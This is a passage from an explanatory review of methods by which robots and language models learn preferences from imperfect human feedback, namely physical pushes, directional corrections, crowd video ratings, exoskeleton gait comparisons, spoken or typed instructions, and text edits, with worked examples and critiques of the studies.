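The learning problem was also very easy. In each task the robot considered only the length of the trajectory and the one feature that was wrong, so it couldn't misread a push meant to lower the cup as a wish to tilt it. The later study by Losey and colleagues, which compared one-feature updates with full ones, still used only three features. The method also can't learn preferences about timing, such as slowing down near a person. Losey and colleagues write that this would require a different way of estimating the intended trajectory.

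### How far one correction should spread

When a person pushes the arm, the robot observes a change at only one moment and has to infer the rest of the trajectory the person intended. Zhang and Dragan treat the corrected waypoint as a new data point and look for the trajectory that passes through it while staying as close as possible to the old one. That trajectory, and therefore what the robot learns, depends on how the robot measures closeness.

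Suppose a trajectory has seven waypoints and the person moves the fourth by 12 centimetres. The start and the goal, waypoints 1 and 7, stay fixed. The table shows how far the others move, in centimetres, under three measures of closeness.

| Measure | Waypoint 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Velocity | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 36 |
| Gaussian, one waypoint wide | 1.5 | 7.3 | 12 | 7.3 | 1.5 | 29.6 |

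The Euclidean measure adds up how far each waypoint has moved, so only the pushed waypoint moves and the path gets a spike. The velocity measure penalizes changes in the steps between waypoints, which spreads the correction evenly toward both ends of the path. The Gaussian measure spreads the correction over a neighbourhood whose width the engineer can choose.

Zhang and Dragan say that Jain and colleagues used the Euclidean version, which moves one waypoint and leaves the rest unchanged. They think this is reasonable for the paths from a random tree, which have only a few waypoints, far apart. On a smooth path with many waypoints, moving just one makes the arm jerk away and back, which the person almost certainly didn't want. If smoothness is one of the features, the robot also learns that jerky motions are better.

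Spreading the correction can also teach the robot something wrong. Suppose the person moved the cup away from a laptop, and a phone lies on the other side of the path near waypoint 2. The velocity measure shifts the cup 4 centimetres toward the phone at that waypoint, so the robot learns to put less weight on avoiding phones. With the Euclidean measure, it learns nothing about the phone.

In simulations with randomly placed objects, wide spreading worked best in simple scenes, but narrow spreading did better as the scenes became more cluttered. A wide change was then more likely to affect something the person hadn't meant to change. Wider spreading also produces larger updates, as the totals in the table suggest, so Zhang and Dragan had to choose a separate step size for each measure.

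They then had 26 students teach a JACO2 arm to carry a cup low over a table and away from a laptop. The students watched a planned motion, named a waypoint, and moved the arm by hand to correct it, up to five times with each measure. The velocity measure led to lower-cost motions than the Euclidean one. The difference was significant in one of the two scenes and marginal in the other. With the velocity measure, students also said the corrected trajectories were closer to what they had in mind and they had less need to keep correcting the robot. They found the arm equally easy to move with both measures, as expected, since only the robot's interpretation of the corrections differed.

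Half the students could correct any waypoint, while the others had to correct the one furthest from the target motion. The students who chose their own waypoints got better results, although they rated their corrected trajectories lower. An untrained person may therefore be better at deciding where to intervene than at judging how much the correction helped.

Bajcsy and colleagues used a measure based on acceleration in 2017. The journal version describes a measure based on velocity, although its first study reports the same results. Neither version tests whether the choice affected the results. Zhang and Dragan's findings suggest that it could have in a more crowded scene, but the three cup tasks had little clutter.

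### Using only the direction of a push

A person correcting the robot can push too far, and their pushes have to be more precise as the robot improves. Suppose a mug is travelling 50 centimetres above the table, and the person wants it at 30 and minds errors in either direction equally. Any push that lowers the mug by less than 40 centimetres is an improvement. Once the mug is down to 32 centimetres, a push that lowers it by more than 4 centimetres makes things worse.

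In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem by ignoring the size of the correction. They assume only that a small movement in the correction's direction would raise the person's true score. In the mug example, any downward push qualifies until the mug reaches 30 centimetres. In general, half of all possible corrections qualify. The robot also doesn't have to guess an intended trajectory, so the engineer doesn't have to choose how corrections spread.

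The method keeps a region of weights that could be the true ones, much like the cutting-plane algorithms of Gollapudi and colleagues. The robot's plan is optimal under its current weights, so a very small push barely changes its score under those weights, but a small push in the person's direction raises the score under the true weights. The true weights must therefore lie on a known side of a flat boundary through the current estimate, and the robot discards everything on the other side. Its next estimate is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region.

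With r weights, each correction removes at least 1/r of the region's volume. For a simulated pendulum with four weights between 0 and 5, 55 corrections are enough to shrink the region to the volume of a four-dimensional cube with sides of 0.2. A simulated two-joint arm with five weights between 0 and 4 needs at most 83. This maximum grows roughly with the square of r. For the 219 weights of the Cornell robots, with the same range and accuracy as the pendulum, it would be about 187,000 corrections.

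Jin and colleagues criticize the regret bound of coactive learning because it doesn't show that the robot finds the true weights. The criticism is correct, but their theorem doesn't fully show this either, because it limits the region's volume, not its length. With two weights, the same accuracy would require an area of 0.04. A strip 5 units long and 0.008 wide has that area, but an estimate at its middle could still be 2.5 units from the truth. In their simulations, however, the estimates approached the true weights.

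Jin and colleagues also used the pendulum to compare their method with the perceptron-style update, which they tested with corrections of three fixed sizes. The perceptron-style update learned faster with larger corrections, but with the two larger sizes it settled on the wrong weights, even though its regret fell toward zero. With the largest size, the regret then rose sharply after about 30 rounds, which they attribute to overcorrection. A real person would probably push more gently as the motion improved, so fixed sizes may exaggerate the problem.

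Jin and colleagues report that in a user study with two games, and in an experiment with a real quadrotor, their method succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections than existing methods. However, the robot restarts its motion after each update instead of changing the rest of the current one, so the method can't directly replace that of Bajcsy and colleagues. Like the other cutting-plane methods, it can also rule out the true weights after a single push in the wrong direction. The robot can reduce that risk by averaging several pushes before each cut, but the person then has to push more times before the robot learns anything.

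## Improvements from crowds, exoskeleton wearers and written language

A person has to be beside a robot arm to push it or move one of its waypoints, and they teach only that robot in that room. A few corrections may be enough for handling one bowl of water, but not for working in every living room. Other researchers have kept the idea of learning from imperfect feedback but changed who gives it or what form it takes.

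### Bad stretches in robot videos

Improving motions on a real robot took too long to repeat in many rooms, so some of the Cornell roboticists collected feedback online. For *PlanIt*, Jain, Das and colleagues (2014) put short videos of a simulated PR2 on a website, where viewers marked stretches of each video as bad, neutral or good. In the main experiments the robot was driving, so a trajectory was a path across the floor. The researchers collected marks on 2,500 videos from 122 bedrooms and living rooms, with people engaged in activities such as watching television or working at a desk.

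Giving a path a mark takes less effort than improving it, but a mark doesn't include a better path or a reason. If the robot passes between a man and his television and also close behind a woman at her desk, a bad mark could be a response to either movement.

The robot learns a separate cost map for each of six activities: walking, watching, interacting, reaching, sitting and working. For someone working at a desk, the cost depends on the robot's direction and distance from the person. For someone watching television, it depends on the robot's direction from the person and from the television, and on where the robot crosses the line between them. The six maps have 30 parameters in total.

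The learning algorithm fits the maps by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. It first uses the current maps to estimate the probability that each activity in the room is the reason a waypoint was marked bad. If the watching map gives the waypoint 0.6, the working map gives it 0.2, and both activities lead to bad marks equally often, the probability for watching is three-quarters. The algorithm then refits each activity's map to the bad waypoints, weighting each waypoint by the probability for that activity, and repeats both steps.

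The algorithm trains only on the bad stretches, so a map shows where bad marks are common, which may differ from where the robot is most annoying. If the robot crossed near the television in 100 videos and viewers marked 30 of them bad, but it crossed right in front of the person in 20 and viewers marked all 20 bad, most of the bad marks would still be near the television. The researchers varied the paths, which should help, and their learned map for watching television did show the area in front of the person as the critical one.

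To test the maps, they took pairs of paths with different marks and counted how often each method ranked the worse path first.

| Method | Error in bedrooms | Error in living rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Staying far from objects | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Hand-written rules for counting interrupted activities | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| TPP | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| PlanIt, trained on the same type of room | 0.32 | 0.19 |
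| PlanIt, trained on the other type | 0.27 | 0.17 |

PlanIt clearly beat TPP in living rooms, but TPP was trained on fewer rooms and used the features from the 2013 arm experiments, so the table doesn't show that a robot learns more from marks than from improvements. In bedrooms, the hand-written rules did about as well as PlanIt, given standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05. PlanIt's error fell as more people contributed marks, which is the main argument for using a crowd.

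The researchers also showed viewers videos of a robot handling a knife near a person. The robot learned from their marks that people want the blade to point away from them and the knife kept especially far from the face. The original object score could not represent either preference. Jain and colleagues show a picture of the learned preferences for this task but report no error rates.

PlanIt doesn't need the improvement assumption, because viewers don't return a better path. It assumes instead that viewers broadly agree, since it learns one cost function for everybody. For a customer who is unusually nervous around knives, the robot would still use the distance that the crowd considers safe.

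### Asking for a longer step

An exoskeleton has to suit its wearer, so a crowd's average preference is little use. The wearer can't easily demonstrate a good walk either, because the machine moves their legs. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) developed the CoSpar method for this problem in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*. They tested it on Atalante, a motorised frame with 12 powered joints that lets its wearer walk without crutches.

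The researchers calculated a library of stable gaits beforehand, for example 15 gaits with step lengths from 8 to 18 centimetres. In each trial, the wearer walks with one gait and compares it with the previous one. The wearer can also ask for steps that are longer or shorter (a change of 2 centimetres) or slightly longer or shorter (1 centimetre).

CoSpar estimates how much the wearer would like each gait and how uncertain each estimate is. It assumes that similar gaits feel similar, so an answer about one gait also changes the estimates for gaits like it. To choose the next gait, it draws one plausible set of scores at random from its estimates and picks the gait with the highest score.

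Learning from comparisons alone is slow because each new comparison takes another walk, and CoSpar chooses both gaits. A wearer who has tried steps of 9 and 10 centimetres can say only that 10 was better. If they add "longer", CoSpar also records that they prefer 12 to 10, although they have never walked with 12. The suggestion provides a second preference from the same walk and indicates which way to change the step length.

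In simulation, the researchers ran CoSpar on 100 random preference functions over a set of 900 gaits, with 150 trials each. A simulated wearer's suggestions improved the results under all three ways of grouping the trials into comparisons. Learning was slowest when every comparison used two new gaits, because 150 trials gave only 75 comparisons, while comparing each gait with the previous one gave 149. However, the suggestions followed the true slope of the preference function, so they were almost guaranteed to point in a good direction.

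Three able-bodied people then tested the exoskeleton in 20 trials each. CoSpar had narrowed down the preferred step lengths after five trials. After all 20, each person walked with the gaits that CoSpar rated highest, average and lowest, without knowing which was which, and ranked them. All three rankings matched CoSpar's. Random guessing would produce this agreement about once in 216 attempts, but the best and worst gaits were also the easiest to tell apart. One person repeated the experiment with two settings at once, pairing step length first with step duration and then with step width, and the rankings again matched.

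All the wearers could make suggestions, so the human trials had no comparison group, and only the simulations show that suggestions speed up learning. The trials also did not test the assumption that suggested gaits are better, because CoSpar records a suggested gait as an improvement before the wearer has tried it. For example, a wearer who takes 12-centimetre steps but would ideally take 12.8-centimetre ones might ask for "longer" and get 14, which is further from the ideal. CoSpar can give suggestions less weight than comparisons, and a later trial near 14 centimetres would probably reveal the mistake.

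A step length is also much simpler than an arm's trajectory. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to many gait parameters by searching along one line at a time through the space of gaits.

### A common recipe for corrections

The general method of Schmittle and colleagues turns each correction into a loss. Besides the assumption about α, it requires this stand-in loss to fall by at least as much as the person's true loss when the robot switches from its own choice to the one the correction favours. An engineer can ensure this by making the stand-in loss steep enough, as long as the true loss is bounded. But no choice of loss can make a careless person's corrections close a fraction α of the gap, as the first assumption requires.

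For coactive learning, the stand-in loss is 0 for the trajectory the user returned and 1 for every other. This loss jumps, so the researchers replace it with a smooth one that is never smaller:

loss = 1 − w · d

Here d is the feature vector of the returned trajectory minus that of the proposed one. The gradient with respect to the weights is −d, so a gradient descent step adds d to the weights, which is the preference perceptron update.

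Their general guarantee fails here. The robot proposed the trajectory it scored highest, so w · d is never positive and, by the same formula, the loss is at least 1 for every correction. The total loss over T corrections is therefore at least T, however good the robot gets.

In the racecar simulation, the car chose among 64 short paths at each step. The programmed teachers corrected it by naming the path they wanted, choosing between the car's path and a random one, or giving a rough instruction such as "avoid doors". Naming a path took the fewest corrections. Neither of the other two methods was consistently more useful than the other.

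The teachers corrected the car only when its loss exceeded a threshold, and in two of the three homes the car stopped improving before it had learned the whole preference. A real user who tolerates small faults would have the same effect. Schmittle and colleagues knew the programs' true loss, so they could have measured α here.

### Instructions in a sentence

The programmed instructions were a substitute for speech. A customer who doesn't want to touch a robot holding a knife could say "stay farther from me", but the robot would have to work out which motion that describes.

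In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on pairs of motions. Each pair came with a sentence describing how the second motion differs from the first, such as "move farther from the stove". The network represents motions and sentences as lists of numbers in the same space. Adding a sentence's numbers to a motion's gives the numbers for an imagined, improved motion.

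A second network then learns to score the imagined motion above both the original and the motions that other sentences would have produced. It learns the latter because the person could have complained about speed but chose to mention the stove, which indicates which fault matters most in a way that an ordinary click does not.

The improved motion is only imagined, so it doesn't matter if a planner fails to find one. But the imagined motion may be impossible. Training keeps each motion's vector within a distance of about 1 from the origin and gives each sentence's vector a length of about 1. The sum of the two vectors can therefore lie well outside the region of real motions, and "a little farther" moves the imagined motion about as far as "much farther".

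Ten people tried the method on a six-joint arm that had to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan. They gave 20 typed instructions and, separately, made 20 choices between pairs of motions. Half started with the instructions and half with the comparisons. Typed instructions scored 23.9 percent higher on the questionnaire and took 11.3 percent less time per answer, because people watched one motion instead of two. Nine of the ten found typed instructions time-efficient, while one found comparisons time-efficient. However, eight people found comparisons convenient, and six found typed instructions convenient.

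In another test, people kept giving instructions until they were satisfied, up to ten times. Some finished quickly and others took much longer. Yang and colleagues suspect that the slower users wanted a motion that wasn't among the 32 available, so neither instructions nor clicks could have produced it.

The researchers only assumed that following an instruction would improve the motion. Their simulated users knew the best motion and chose instructions that pointed toward it. After every five answers, the real users rated the motion that ranked best under the learned score. Nobody rated the imagined motions, most of which couldn't be shown. Ratings with language dropped between the fifth and tenth answers, though this might be chance in such a small group.

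### Words that explain a push

A user can also add a sentence to a physical correction. In the earlier example, a user moved a cup away from a laptop and accidentally tipped it, so the robot learned to prefer tilted cups. If the user had said "keep away from the laptop" at the same time, the robot could have ignored the tilt.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use one language model to pick out the features that a sentence refers to. Another estimates how much the weight on each should change and how confident it is. The robot combines these estimates with the push. For each feature, their assumptions give

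change in weight = (d + μ/v_L) / (1/v_P + 1/v_L)

where d is the change in the feature from the push and μ is the change in weight that the language model suggests. The variance v_L is large when the language model is unsure, and v_P is small when the sentence doesn't refer to the feature. Without a useful sentence, v_L is huge and the formula reduces to v_P × d, the ordinary update for a push.

In the cup example, the push changed clearance by +0.3 and shortness and uprightness by −0.2 each. Suppose the language model outputs +0.5 for clearance and both variances are 1. The weight on clearance rises by (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4. If v_P is 0.01 for the other two features and the sentence gives no information about them, their weights fall by 0.002, compared with 0.2 under the perceptron.

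A robot starting from zero would still rank the tilted cup first, but by about 0.001 instead of 0.12, so even a slight existing preference for upright cups would reverse the order. The sentence keeps the robot from learning most of the wrong preference, but it doesn't teach the robot to keep the cup upright, because the user never mentioned that.

In simulated driving and manipulation, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned weights by more than 70 percent compared with learning from pushes alone or combining pushes with language in simpler ways. Participants in two user studies found QuickLAP easier to understand and preferred the behaviour it learned. However, it assumes more than coactive learning does, because its formula treats the language model's suggestion as centred on the true change in the weights, whereas coactive learning only needs the user's motion to be better than the robot's.

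### Adding what the robot doesn't measure

QuickLAP can reweight only the features that the robot already has. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which changes the list of features itself. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model checks whether any existing feature covers the complaint. If none does, it writes code for a new one, such as distance to the laptop. It then broadens the feature to other electronic devices and removes features that no longer seem relevant.

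This is similar to using the Cornell attributes for liquids and electronics, except that no engineer has to list the attributes first. It could also generalize too far, since someone worried about an expensive laptop may not care about a calculator.

The researchers tested FLEX on grid navigation, on a seven-joint arm, and with corrections from real people. It earned higher rewards than systems that could make fewer kinds of edits. In the grid tests, for example, a system that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when the correction required a new feature, but 0.59 when it required making an existing feature more general.

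FLEX uses sentences only to decide which features matter and learns the weights from demonstrations, so it loses the main convenience of coactive learning. It also assumes that the user has the best motion in mind and describes how the robot's motion differs from it. An engineer could combine FLEX with the preference perceptron by using sentences to choose the features and improved trajectories to set the weights. The regret bound would then apply from the last change to the feature list, if the final list contained everything the user cared about.

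### Edits to a draft

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) brought the protocol back to text in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. They treat a user's edit of a language model's draft as the improved answer, and extend the regret bound to models whose score isn't a weighted sum of features. Their "users" were stronger language models with a known reward, so they could estimate α and vary it from 0.1 to 1. The learner improved at every value of α, and faster when the edits were better. It kept improving when more than a third of the edits to its summaries made them worse. A GPT-4 judge preferred its summaries to the original model's 67 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a learner trained on choices between two of its own drafts. Much of that advantage may come from the stronger model's writing, which only the coactive learner saw. These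 experiments test what happens when the improvement assumption holds or fails, but not how often people's edits satisfy it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied feedback in real conversations, which is noisier than a deliberate edit. Training on what users asked for in that feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.
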